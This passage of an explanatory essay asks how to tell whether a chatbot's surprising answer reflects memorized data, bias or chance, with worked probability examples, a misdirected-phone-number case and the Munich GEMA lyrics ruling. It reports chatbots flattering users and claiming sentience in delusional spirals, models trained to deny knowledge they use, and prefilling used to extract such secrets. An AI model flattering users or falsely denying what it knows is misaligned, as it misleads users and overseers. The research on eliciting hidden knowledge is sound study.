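Frequent mentions in the training data don't explain Elias. His name was about 900 times as common in the generated stories as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels. Hamilton and Mimno also searched the public training data of the Allen Institute's OLMo 3, and fewer than 4% of the stories in its chat training contained any of the 11 words. They suspect that chat training favours a few inoffensive stories over the fan fiction and adult content that make up much of the rest, but they have not shown it. Genbeta's *¿Quién es Elías, el farero?* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno also found pieces of Elias stories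 in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. Developers train models on such collections, so one model's patterns may pass to others.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found similar repetition across a wider range of requests. They gave 25 models the same 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each, and used software to score how similar the responses were in meaning, with a maximum of 1. For 79% of model-request pairs, the model's responses had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Alibaba models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

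Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these scores need a better baseline. For reference, Jiang and colleagues gave the similarity of responses to unrelated requests, which is bound to be low. Schaeffer and colleagues looked at pairs of responses that expressed different ideas in answer to the same request, and 20% to 32% of those pairs also scored above 0.8. This weakens the case based on similarity scores, but their own results still show a great deal of repetition. When they asked 15 models from three companies for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the responses compared time to a river.

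Reports from a thousand users who get the same answer from one model are not independent, just as readers of the same newspaper will all report the same misprint. Suppose one user's report multiplies the odds of some explanation by five. Ten independent reports would multiply the odds by 5^10, or nearly ten million, but if all ten come from the same tendency in one model, the last nine add almost nothing.

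Agreement between models from different companies is better evidence, at least on factual questions. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. If the same rate applied to Halloran's birthday, a second model would repeat a date the first had consistently invented about one time in ten. Its agreement would then multiply the odds that the date was not invented by at most about ten. The real factor could be much lower if the models tend to produce the same date or were trained on each other's output.

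### How much ten identical answers are worth

Ten identical answers in fresh conversations show that the model tends to give 9 November for Halloran under those conditions. They don't show that the date is true, because a model can repeat a false answer just as persistently. Gemini, for example, repeatedly gave a Spanish engineer's number as a pharmacy's contact. The identical answers also don't show whether the model memorized the date, worked it out or invented it.

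The user can estimate how often the chatbot repeats the same invented answer by using other club members as matched controls. Suppose the user asks ten times for the birthday of each of 40 members whose names appear in the same race results as Halloran's, and the chatbot gives the same wrong date all ten times for eight of them. It then repeats an invented date for about one person in five, so ten identical answers for Halloran multiply the odds of memorization over guessing by at most five. The hypothetical prior odds of 1 to 50 would rise to at most 1 to 10.

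Halloran's confirmation of the date is much stronger evidence. If the model's most frequent guesses are spread evenly over the year, the confirmation favours memorization by a factor of 365. Multiplying this by the factor of five for stability gives a likelihood ratio of about 1,825, which raises the odds of memorization to roughly 36 to 1. The factor of 365 counts only once, because a model that repeats one guess will be right all ten times or wrong all ten times.

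## Coincidence and base rates

The 36 to 1 odds for Halloran's birthday are based on a single conversation. But people send chatbots billions of messages, so some of the chatbots' guesses are bound to be right. Before treating a right answer as remarkable, we should know the base rate of lucky guesses, meaning how common they are in general.

### The law of truly large numbers

In 1989, the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Frederick Mosteller named this principle the law of truly large numbers, which holds that "with a large enough sample, any outrageous thing is likely to happen". In a passage that Singal (2004) quotes in *Coincidences*, they imagine a coincidence that happens to one person in a million each day. In a population of 250 million, it would happen 250 times a day and close to 100,000 times a year.

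Chatbots provide many more opportunities for coincidence. In mid-2025, ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users, who sent about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026* notes that ChatGPT now has more than a billion weekly users, but that OpenAI has not disclosed a newer daily message count. If each user still sends as many messages, the total is now about 3.6 billion a day. Even at 2.5 billion, a coincidence with a one-in-a-million chance per message would happen about 2,500 times a day.

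Suppose that one message in a million (an invented figure) asks for the birthday of someone ChatGPT has no information about, and that ChatGPT always guesses. It would then make 2,500 such guesses a day, and about seven would be right. Over a year, about 2,500 users would see it state a correct birthday that it had neither memorized nor worked out.

Diaconis and Mosteller's best-known example is a woman who won the New Jersey lottery twice. The New York Times put the odds at 1 in 17 trillion, which is the chance that someone who buys one ticket in each of two New Jersey lotteries wins both. Diaconis and Mosteller called this the correct answer to "a not very relevant question". The newspaper would have run the same story about any other double winner, so Stephen Samuels and George McCabe of Purdue University calculated the chance of a double winner somewhere in the United States. It was better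 than even over seven years, and better than 1 in 30 over the four months between the woman's two wins.

Similarly, the 1 in 365 chance of guessing Halloran's birthday applies to one guess about one woman. It doesn't measure how often a story like hers will turn up somewhere.

### Which stories people tell

People are more likely to talk about a chatbot giving them a stranger's correct birthday than a wrong one. Of the 912,500 guesses a year in the example above, 2,500 are right and 910,000 are wrong. If one user in ten posts about a right answer and one in 10,000 posts about a wrong one, the public sees 250 accounts of right answers and 91 of wrong ones. Nearly three quarters of the accounts are then about correct guesses, although fewer than 0.3% of the guesses were correct.

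This filter doesn't change the odds in a single case that someone has checked. With prior odds of 1 to 50, the odds that Halloran's correct date came from memorization rather than guessing are still 7.3 to 1, because that ratio compares only memorized right answers with guessed right answers, so leaving out the wrong ones doesn't affect it.

Readers can't tell from the stories whether 1 to 50 was a sensible figure. Estimating it requires knowing how often chatbots get it wrong, and hardly anyone posts about those cases. Hundreds of forum posts about correctly revealed birthdays are therefore very weak evidence that chatbots often memorize birthdays.

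A group of 23 people has a better than even chance of including two with the same birthday, because 23 people form 253 pairs (World Economic Forum, *The science behind coincidences. Or why they're not all that surprising*, 2016). But it takes 253 other people to give an even chance that one of them shares Halloran's birthday. People also count near matches as hits. If two events match whenever they fall within 24 hours of each other, about 16 random events in a year are enough for an even chance of a match, according to the lecture slides *Coincidences, near misses and one-in-a-million chances*.

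A user may be almost as impressed if the chatbot gives 8 or 10 November, or if the date turns out to be the birthday of Halloran's husband. If the user would accept a date within one day of the birthday of Halloran or any of five relatives, up to 18 dates count as hits, and the chance of a lucky hit rises from 1 in 365 to about 1 in 20. Most people don't decide beforehand which dates they would accept, so they can't correct for the higher chance afterwards.

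### The engineer who kept getting calls

A single lucky guess can't explain what happened to the Spanish engineer whose mobile number Gemini Flash gave out as a pharmacy's. The engineer, whom Pérez Colomé calls only Fernando, received at least eight misdirected calls and messages between August and October 2026. The first came from a woman who wanted a refund for an eight-day-old order. Others asked about a gynaecological laser treatment, a used mountain bike, an order of mangoes in Toledo and where to take a car for cleaning.

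When Fernando could find out where people had got his number, it was usually from Gemini Flash. In one case, ChatGPT had given the number, next to some Cyrillic text, to a Russian man who wanted to ask a restaurant for work as a cook. As the calls became more frequent, Fernando began to doubt that the models were just hallucinating.

A Google search for the number found nothing, according to Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* (2026). Fernando has had the line since 2021 and suspects that it used to belong to a company. Linda Petrini, an AI safety researcher, thinks the number may have appeared on business webpages that ended up in the models' data. José Hernández-Orallo, a professor at the Polytechnic University of Valencia, suggests that the models may have generated the number even if it never belonged to a business. He says they don't produce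 digits perfectly at random, so some combinations can come up repeatedly.

Google also called the case a possible hallucination. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why the same number kept coming up.

A chatbot can give out a real person's phone number without having any private data, because a number it invents may happen to belong to somebody. Spanish mobile numbers, for example, have nine digits and begin with 6 or with 71 to 74, which allows about 140 million of them. If 60 million are in use (an assumed figure, somewhat more than one per inhabitant), a number invented at random in this format would belong to somebody about 43% of the time.

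The probability that an invented number belongs to Fernando in particular is only 1 in 140 million, if all numbers are equally likely.

The number of reported cases also depends on how often the person who gets the call finds out why and reports it. Most callers apologize and hang up, and Fernando learned about Gemini only because the pharmacy's customer sent him a screenshot. Suppose people call 100,000 invented phone numbers and reach 43,000 strangers. If one stranger in 100 learns that a chatbot was responsible, and one in 100 of those tells a journalist, there will be about four news stories (both rates are hypothetical). A report of one misdirected call is therefore no reason to suspect anything but chance, however unlikely it was that this particular person would get one.

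### Could chance produce eight calls?

Suppose people called or messaged N invented Spanish mobile numbers during those three months, and each of the M possible numbers was equally likely. The average number of calls per number is λ = N/M, and the expected count of numbers that get exactly k calls is

M × e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

If N is ten million and M is 140 million, λ is 1/14, and the expected count of numbers that get exactly eight calls is about 0.000002.

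This figure allows for the law of truly large numbers because it covers every possible Spanish mobile number. The probability for Fernando's number alone is about 1.6 × 10^-14, but quoting that would repeat the newspaper's mistake about the lottery winner. If we also included a hundred countries like Spain, the expected count would be only 0.0002.

The result depends heavily on two uncertain quantities: how many invented numbers people called, and how many of Fernando's eight contacts came from chatbots. He couldn't trace all eight. The table shows the result if only four came from chatbots.

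| Calls to invented numbers in three months | Expected count of numbers called exactly four times | Expected count of numbers called exactly eight times |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.0000015 | 2 × 10^-22 |
| 1 million | 0.015 | 2 × 10^-14 |
| 10 million | 140 | 0.000002 |

With ten million calls, about 140 numbers would get exactly four, and Fernando's experience wouldn't be remarkable. But that would mean more than 100,000 calls a day in Spain to numbers that chatbots had made up. A total of 100,000 for the whole period seems much more realistic, and at that total even four calls to one number are far too many to explain by chance. If the other four came from somewhere else, they would also need an explanation, such as an old listing under his number, which would support Petrini's suggestion.

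People would have had to make about 53 million calls to invented numbers before we could expect even one number to receive eight or more by chance. Nearly a third of all Spanish mobile numbers would then have received at least one call, and Fernando's story would have been unlikely to make the news.

So uniform chance fails. The models must have favoured his number for some reason.

### Favourite digits or an old listing

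Hernández-Orallo's explanation requires only a modest bias in how the model picks digits. If people made 100,000 calls to invented numbers and eight went to Fernando, his number accounted for about one in 12,500 of those calls. Suppose the model always starts with a 6 and then chooses eight more digits. If every digit is equally likely, the probability of producing his number is 1 in 100 million. If the model instead gives each of his remaining eight digits a probability of 31%, the probability rises to about 1 in 12,000.

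A low temperature setting could account for much of such a preference. If a digit has an 18% probability at a temperature of 1 and the other nine are equally likely, its probability rises to about 30% at 0.5. Models do have strong preferences when they invent other things, as Hamilton and Mimno found with the name Elias, but that is only an analogy and doesn't show that any model favours Fernando's digits.

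The ChatGPT case is evidence that the cause is not unique to Gemini. If ChatGPT had invented numbers uniformly at random and people had called 100,000 of them, the chance that at least one call reached Fernando would be about 1 in 1,400. Either a webpage that both companies had collected or a tendency that both models had learned from similar training data would explain the overlap.

The variety of the businesses is a problem for the simplest version of the old-listing theory. Elia (2026) stresses in *ChatGPT y Gemini dan por error el móvil de un particular* that the businesses had no apparent connection with one another. If the number had belonged to a bicycle shop before 2021, a model might well give it to someone looking for a used mountain bike, but it is less clear why the model would give it to someone who had ordered mangoes. A directory or web designer whose number was on the pages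 of many different businesses would fit better, but a search would then have been more likely to find at least one surviving page.

Scammers are another source of wrong numbers. Rueda (2026), in *Cuando la IA da tu número de teléfono a desconocidos*, quotes Petrini on cases in which scammers planted fake customer-service numbers online and Google's AI summaries displayed them. That is unlikely here because a scammer gains nothing from calls that go to Fernando.

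A journalist could test the digit theory without Google's help. There are 72 numbers that differ from Fernando's in exactly one of the last eight digits. If the model gives each of his digits a probability of 31% and the alternatives share the rest equally, the model should produce each of these 72 numbers about a quarter as often as his, which would mean about two misdirected calls each over the same period. About 31 of the numbers should be in use, and most of their owners should remember strangers asking for a shop or a clinic.

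If the model memorized his number, the neighbouring numbers should get far fewer calls. In the *Secret Sharer* experiment with a planted nine-digit number, the second most probable number differed by one digit and was about one-fifteenth as probable. If the neighbouring numbers have had no calls, that would be evidence against a simple preference for certain digits, but it wouldn't prove memorization. A real model chooses each digit based on the earlier ones, so it could favour a whole sequence without favouring similar ones.

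Anyone can also ask the same version of Gemini Flash for the WhatsApp numbers of invented businesses, in fresh conversations with web search off. No page can list a number for a business that doesn't exist, so if Fernando's number comes up for invented pharmacies, garages and restaurants alike, the model tends to produce it in general. If it comes up only for bicycle shops or only for one town, an old listing becomes a more likely source. If it comes up only with web search on, the models probably found it on a live page that the Google search missed. At a rate of one in 12,500, a tester would need about 37,500 requests for a 95% chance of seeing the number at least once.

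Google could do much better by calculating how likely its model is to give the number after different questions and searching the training data for the number in every common format. Fernando's phone company might also be able to say whether a business had the line before 2021. An old advertisement with the number would strongly support Petrini's explanation, particularly if the model were most likely to give the number for that kind of business. Without such an advertisement, Hernández-Orallo's explanation seems somewhat more likely, because it requires only a modest preference for the number and accounts for the unrelated businesses.

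### Can base rates explain anything away?

People who take coincidences seriously often complain that sceptics can dismiss any coincidence by citing large numbers. In *How Skeptics Misapply the Law of Very Large Numbers*, Rawlette (2019) rightly objects that a world population of 7 billion doesn't automatically make a person's coincidence insignificant. The law explains a coincidence only if the number of opportunities, multiplied by the probability of each, gives a reasonable number of expected cases, so citing the law without doing this calculation explains nothing.

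The multiplication can also show that chance is not enough to explain a coincidence. A bridge player can be dealt any of 635,013,559,600 hands, only one of which is all 13 spades. *Unlikely Events and Coincidence* calculates that 20 million players, each playing 30 hands a week, should see one such hand in 20 years. Players report perhaps a dozen a year, which is about 240 times too many. The usual reason is that a prankster has stacked the deck. The rarity of the hand alone would not support that conclusion, because every other hand is just as rare.

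Noticing a coincidence can be a good way to start an investigation. *Coincidence Judgment in Causal Reasoning* describes the sense of coincidence as a sign that an unknown cause may be at work. *From mere coincidences to meaningful discoveries* (Griffiths and Tenenbaum, 2007) gives the example of the physician Ignaz Semmelweis, who noticed that a doctor injured during an autopsy had symptoms similar to those of patients on his ward. This helped lead him to his theory of contagion.

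Chatbots have many chances to guess correctly, but a lucky guess quickly becomes unlikely as the answer gets longer and more exact. Suppose, unrealistically, that ChatGPT answered all 2.5 billion messages a day with a guess at some secret, and that all the possible answers to each were equally likely. The table shows how many guesses would be right in a year.

| Secret | Possible answers | Expected right guesses in a year |
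|---|---|---|
| A birthday | 365 | 2.5 billion |
| A person's Spanish mobile number | 140 million | 6,500 |
| A random nine-digit membership number | 1 billion | 900 |
| A random 16-digit code | 10^16 | 0.00009 |

The 16-digit code would come up by chance about once in 11,000 years, and a 50-token passage with a probability of 10^-21 about once in a billion years. A large number of outputs can therefore explain a correct birthday, but not a page of someone's unpublished report.

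A long answer helps rule out coincidence only if it is exact. A 500-word description of Halloran as a loyal friend who sometimes doubts herself fits nearly everyone. Accepting near matches also makes a lucky hit more likely. If a user accepts a nine-digit number with up to one wrong digit, 82 numbers qualify instead of one.

Short facts need a different safeguard, such as setting the test in advance. A large number of attempts makes lucky hits inevitable only when people can search all of them for successes. If the user suspects that the chatbot knows the birthdays of rowing club members, they can choose two other members, have them seal their birthdays in envelopes, and ask the chatbot once about each. If it guesses uniformly, the chance that it gets both right is 1 in 133,225. The billions of other messages sent that day don't change these odds, because the user chose both questions before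 seeing any answers.

The user has to report the result whatever it is, and shouldn't add a third member if the second answer is wrong. If the chatbot gets both right, luck is a very unlikely explanation, though the model may still have worked out the dates from public pages or found them in a search.

Fernando could do something similar by starting a new count of calls that people trace to a chatbot. His number is now chosen in advance, whereas the newspaper picked the most unusual case from 140 million possible numbers. Even if people in Spain call ten million invented numbers over the next three months, the probability that he gets three or more of those calls is only about 1 in 17,000 if the numbers are uniformly random. If the calls have stopped, he learns much less, since Google and OpenAI may have blocked his number after the story appeared.

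## How one striking answer becomes a belief in hidden model knowledge

Hardly anyone who gets a surprising answer from a chatbot responds by sealing birthdays in envelopes. It is more natural to ask the chatbot what else it knows. Suppose the user who got Ines Halloran's birthday does this, and the chatbot replies that the rowing club's committee has secretly agreed to sell the boathouse. The user can't check this, but the chatbot was right about the birthday, so the user believes it and warns the other members. The reasoning has four steps:

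1. The chatbot told me something true and unpublished.
2. So it has access to unpublished information.
3. So it holds more than it says.
4. So I should believe what it says about other secrets.

### How far each step holds

When people call information "unpublished", they usually know only that a search failed to find it, and they can also overlook what they told the chatbot themselves. In the interviews for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), a substantial group of participants thought that a chatbot's memory lasts only as long as one conversation. If the product saves notes between conversations, someone who believes this could easily mistake a detail they shared last month for a revelation.

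Even if no public source gives Halloran's birthday, saying the model has "access to unpublished information" generalizes from one fact to a whole category. A model learns from particular documents. If its training data included a members-only newsletter, it may have memorized other things from that newsletter, but that gives us little reason to think the committee's minutes were in the data too.

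A rough calculation with invented figures shows how little the birthday should add to the boathouse story's credibility. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the training data included the committee's private papers, among them a list of members' birthdays. Suppose also that the chatbot's claims about the club's plans are true 80% of the time if the papers were included and 5% of the time if they weren't. Without the birthday, the story has about a 5.8% chance of being true.

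The earlier estimates gave the chatbot a 2% chance of stating a date memorized from the newsletter. If the committee's list would add another 4 percentage points, and the chatbot otherwise guesses, it is about 2.7 times as likely to give a correct birthday with the papers in its training data as without them. A correct birthday therefore raises the chance that the papers were in the training data from 1% to 2.7%, and the probability of the boathouse story to 7.0%.

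The result would be very different if the chatbot had recited a page of genuine minutes word for word, because the next page might mention the sale. Confirming one passage of the document that Claude recited gave good reason to take the neighbouring passages seriously.

Practically every large model contains more information than appears in its answers, including models that have never surprised anyone, so the birthday is not evidence that this one does. Such a model can also generate a false account of a boathouse sale. To trust a chatbot's claims about secrets, we would need a record of such claims that somebody had checked, including the wrong ones.

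### Why one correct answer earns so much trust

The psychologist Bertram Forer described the same mistake in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949), warning of a "great danger" when people treat the confirmation of one prediction as confirmation of the person or instrument that made it. Personal validation was his term for testing a description by asking the person described whether it is correct. Psychologists also use the term subjective validation for when a statement seems correct because it has a personal meaning for the listener.

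Forer gave 39 psychology students a questionnaire about things like hobbies, reading and ambitions. A week later, each student received a typed personality sketch with their name on it. The sketches all contained the same 13 statements, mostly from an astrology book, such as "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself." On average, the students accepted 10.2 of the statements as true and rated the sketch 4.3 out of 5.

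The students' opinion of the questionnaire matters more here. All but one rated it at least 4 out of 5 as a way of revealing personality, and these ratings had no significant relationship to how many of the statements they accepted. One student accepted only five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but still gave the questionnaire a 4. Students seem to have needed only a few correct statements to approve of the questionnaire, and to have given little weight to the wrong ones. They may also have trusted it because their teacher had designed it.

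People's tendency to accept such general descriptions as personal, usually called the Barnum effect, has also appeared outside the 1940s classroom. In *Getting Students Interested in Psychological Measurement by Experiencing the Barnum Effect* (2024), 2,269 psychology students took a short fake test online. Of these students, 85% rated the test's effectiveness above the neutral point, and 77% were willing to use it in their future work.

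*The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment* (Dickson and Kelly, 1985) points out that people accept many general personality statements because the statements fit, so gullibility alone doesn't explain why they accept them. Most people would reject a specific falsehood, such as a claim that they have one brown eye and one grey eye. In one study the paper reviews, students called a general sketch accurate but, when asked directly, recognized that it didn't describe them as unique individuals. A user impressed by a chatbot's description of their character can ask whether it would fit their neighbour equally well.

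Halloran's birthday is too specific for the Barnum effect to explain why it impressed the user, but the effect can explain the next part of the conversation. If the user asks what the chatbot has noticed about them, it might reply that they are hiding a disappointment from their family. This fits a great many people, but after the birthday, the user may take it as a second revelation.

Attributing a prediction to AI can also make it more convincing. In *Super-intelligence or Superstition* (Lee, Amores and colleagues, 2024), 238 people filled in questionnaires and played an investment game. They then saw invented predictions about their investing behaviour, attributed to AI, astrology or personality psychology. Participants in the study's reference group, who received favourable predictions, rated the AI predictions about 5.1 out of 7 for validity. Astrology scored 0.66 points lower, and personality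 psychology scored about the same as AI. Unfavourable predictions scored 1.19 points lower than favourable ones.

People who found the astrological predictions more believable also tended to believe the AI ones. The researchers found no clear evidence that analytical thinkers were less likely to believe the predictions. Because the researchers had made up the predictions, the experiment measures how people respond to a supposed source, not how they would respond to a real chatbot that had just got something right.

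Real chatbots also make things up about their users. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) reports that models build profiles of users that go beyond the evidence, and that the models that accumulated the most inferences almost never revised them. Comparing models by their own reports is misleading, because those that reported fewer unsupported inferences tended to make more of them, though this comparison was exploratory. A single model could still rank its own claims moderately well, so asking a chatbot which of its claims about you are the shakiest may help, but its general assurance that it doesn't make things up is worth very little.

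People can later misremember how they judged an answer. Three weeks after revealing the trick, Forer asked 32 of the students to write down from memory the ratings they had given. None of the 32 remembered a higher rating than they had given, but eight of the 16 who had given the sketch the top rating remembered a lower one. Forer thought they were protecting their self-esteem.

He didn't test whether a story improves each time someone tells it, but his result is a good reason to work from the saved conversation rather than the user's memory. Someone who recalls that they "just asked, and it told me" may have rejected two wrong dates first, and can leave those out without meaning to deceive anyone.

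### How a conversation strengthens the belief

After the correct birthday, the user might ask, "What else aren't you allowed to tell me?" The question assumes that there is a secret, and a chatbot that answers on that assumption has to produce one. Microsoft's Bing chatbot produced its tale of spying through webcams after someone asked for a juicy story. The chatbot's answer becomes context for the next question, so later answers may add details, such as a buyer and a price for the boathouse sale.

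A simple check is to open two new conversations and ask the chatbot to confirm in one that it has confidential information about the club, and in the other that it has none. If it agrees both times, its agreement is not evidence for either claim.

*Technological folie à deux*, named after the psychiatric term for a delusion shared by two people, describes how a user and a chatbot can amplify each other's beliefs. The researchers simulated conversations that began with a user wondering whether their colleagues had left them out of lunch on purpose. In their example, the chatbot agrees and adapts to what the user has said, the user looks for confirmation, and both sides' messages become more paranoid. The simulated user showed the biases that the theory requires, so the simulation illustrates how such a spiral could work but doesn't measure how often one happens.

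Evidence also comes from real conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the chat histories of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm, according to their own or their families' reports. The histories contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. A language model labelled each message, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

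More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, a broad category that includes affirming or flattering the user and even simply summarizing what the user had said. But the chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages, and presented themselves as sentient in 21.2%. One told a user, "This isn't standard AI behavior. This is emergence." About half of the histories involved new scientific theories, such as theories of faster-than-light travel.

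When a user treated the chatbot as a person, the chatbot was 2.3 times as likely to present itself as sentient within the next three messages. After it did so, the rest of the conversation was more than 50% longer on average. This doesn't show that such claims prolong conversations, because someone fascinated by machine consciousness will probably both raise the subject and stay longer.

One participant died by suicide, and others lost weeks to these beliefs, which seriously harmed their work and relationships. These people had received thousands of fluent messages that mostly agreed with them, so the errors were harder for them to see than for an outsider.

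One case shows how reasonable such a belief can seem. A participant asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality, then pasted the message into many new conversations. The chatbot claimed that this had caused "emergent behavior". The participant did see the same character return each time, but the information that brought it back was in the pasted message, which was part of each conversation's context.

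Another participant began by using a chatbot to write fiction and ended up believing that it was a sentient version of a fictional character. If a user asks a chatbot to play an AI that has read its makers' secret files, it will describe those files in the same confident first person that it uses for everything else. Someone who sees only a screenshot can't tell that the description was role-play.

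The study by Moore and colleagues doesn't show how common such experiences are, because its participants were volunteers, many of them from a support group, and it had no comparison group of ordinary users. About 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o, which is now an old model. The label most relevant to hidden knowledge covered chatbots' false claims about what they can do or have access to. A model applied this label, and its results matched human readers' judgments hardly more than chance would predict, so the study gives no reliable figure for how often chatbots claim secret access.

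Conversations with a chatbot can also weaken a belief. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, people who believed a conspiracy theory became about 12% less certain of it after a model argued against it. The effect was about the same whether they thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert. Unlike a chatbot in an ordinary conversation, the model had instructions to challenge the belief.

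### What researchers mean by hidden knowledge

The idea that models hold information they don't state is also a serious research topic. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked whether a model's internal activity can identify correct answers better than its outputs can. They tested three open models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on about 1,700 questions such as who wrote a book or which company made a product:

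1. **Collect possible answers.** They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, took the model's most probable answer as well, and added the correct one if it was missing.
2. **Score them from outside.** They used the probability the model gave each answer, and also the probability that it would say "True" when asked whether the answer was correct.
3. **Score them from inside.** They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity and estimates whether an answer is right. Its training questions were different from the test questions.
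4. **Compare the rankings.** For each method, they calculated

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer)

For example, one question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76%, and BMW makes an engine called the B58. Two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones made eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The model's probabilities ranked three of the eight pairs correctly, so K was 0.375. The probe ranked all eight correctly, so its K was 1.

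The probe's K was on average 40% higher than that of the best outside method, though the gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. A chatbot's failure to state a fact, even after many attempts, is therefore weak evidence that the model contains no trace of it.

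None of this shows that the model has access to unrecorded facts, because the correct answers all came from Wikidata, a public database. "Hidden" here means that the model fails to give the answer when it generates text in the usual way, much as a person can know a word but be unable to recall it. The probe can also only rank the candidate answers on its list, so someone has to include the right one.

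A researcher with access to a model's internal activity could use a similar probe to rank all 365 possible birthdays for Halloran. If 9 November came first, that would be evidence that the model has information it doesn't normally state, but it wouldn't show where the model got it. A user who presses a chatbot for secrets can't run this kind of test, because they see only what the model writes.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, studied something closer to secrecy in the everyday sense. They trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One model answered as if it knew the user was a woman, but said it didn't know the user's gender when asked directly. The researchers then tested how well various techniques helped another model, acting as an auditor, guess the secret.

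The most effective techniques used prefilling, in which someone writes the beginning of the model's reply and the model continues from there. Their success shows that a model's denial can be false. But the researchers had themselves put the secrets into the models, so they could tell a correct guess from an invented one. A user who tries prefilling on a commercial chatbot has no known answer to compare the result with. If the reply starts with "The secret I have been hiding is", even a model that has no secret will probably continue it with something.

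### Secrets that companies do keep

It is reasonable to think that AI companies keep secrets. These have included their training data, the hidden instructions behind many chatbots and, until January 2026, the document that Claude recited.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies reported them to the US government and restricted access to the findings. They are not publishing their methods or exactly when they found the weaknesses. They say the weaknesses aren't an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

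This confirmed case shows that AI models can help find something important that no public source contains, and people will reasonably wonder what else the companies are holding back. But the statement is about what researchers learned with unreleased models. It is no reason to think that a public chatbot has the findings, which could reach it only through its training or its context.

Suppose a chatbot tells a user that it knows the secret weakness and describes it. The chatbot could have invented the description from news reports about the statement. The description could also be partly right without any leak, because the weaknesses are mathematical and have always existed, so a capable enough model might find one from public mathematics. The companies say they are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop such attacks, which makes sense only if they think their models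 could help.

The user can't compare the description with the real findings, but a cryptographer could check whether the mathematics works. If it does, the weakness is real, whatever its source. A description whose mathematics fails is wrong, even if the chatbot sounded confident and a real secret exists.

### The cost of dismissing every report

People who have seen many false alarms may start to call every such report a hallucination. They will usually be right, so they may not notice the real leaks they miss. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 reports involve a real leak of private information (an invented figure). Someone who dismisses all 1,000 will be right 98% of the time but will miss every leak.

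A report is worth checking when the probability of a leak, multiplied by the harm that ignoring a real one would cause, is greater than the effort of checking. At a probability of 2%, an hour of checking is justified if it could prevent harm equivalent to more than 50 hours of someone's time. An exposed home address or medical record could easily be that serious. This assumes that the check would find the leak and that someone could then limit the damage.

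Anyone who assumed that strange output is always invented would have ignored all 155 answers on Cloudflare's servers that contained other customers' text. If Barry Smethurst had accepted the WhatsApp assistant's claim that James Gray's number was fictional, Gray might never have learned that a chatbot was giving it out.

The person harmed is often not the person who used the chatbot. Strangers contacted Daniel Abraham and the Spanish engineer because of answers that neither man had asked for. Calling such an answer a hallucination doesn't stop the calls, but the explanation affects the remedy. A company can block a phone number that its model keeps inventing, but if the number came from a page in the training data, that page may expose other people.

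Blanket dismissal is also a poor way to help someone who believes a chatbot has revealed secret information. If a friend tells Halloran's user that chatbots make everything up, the user can answer that Halloran's birthday really is 9 November. The friend would do better to agree that the date is right and then ask what it has to do with the boathouse.

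## Deciding a case: standards of proof and a worked example

Courts, regulators and AI companies already have to judge where a chatbot's answer came from, but they ask different questions, so evidence that wins a lawsuit may not qualify for a bug bounty.

### Song lyrics in a Munich court

In November 2025 a German court found that two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, had memorized the lyrics of nine German songs. The plaintiff was GEMA, which licenses music for songwriters and publishers. The judgment is LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), and the finding rests on four facts:

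1. The lyrics were in the training data, which OpenAI did not dispute.
2. GEMA's lawyers asked simple questions, such as what the chorus of a named song was, and the chatbot answered with recognizable lyrics.
3. The chatbot did not search the web.
4. The lyrics are too long and complex for chance to explain the match.

OpenAI objected that GEMA had tried its prompts several times and had told some of the chatbots that they were experts who knew all song lyrics. It also pointed out that nearly all the outputs differed from the originals, and called these outputs hallucinations. To show that a user can steer a model towards a lyric, it submitted a riddle made of 13 small tasks, such as multiplying six by six. The answers combined to form lines from two of the songs.

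The court agreed that users can provoke an output, but thought the riddle supported GEMA because it showed how much a user has to steer the model to do so. The riddle supplied much of the answer, as did the prompt that got Jalen Brunson's remark out of Llama 2, whereas GEMA's questions contained little more than the titles. The differences from the originals don't refute memorization either, because Claude's recitation of its real training document also contained errors.

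A judge in a German civil case has to be personally convinced of a disputed fact. In 1970 Germany's Federal Court of Justice described this as enough certainty to silence doubts without completely excluding them. The Munich court gave no probability and used no matched controls, and it hardly needed them for whole song lyrics. But its reasoning started from OpenAI's admission about the training data. When someone reports that a model revealed a secret, the dispute is usually over whether the secret was in the training data.

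OpenAI has appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court, according to GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators*. *GEMA v. OpenAI*, from the law-firm tracker HLC, lists the case as pending there.

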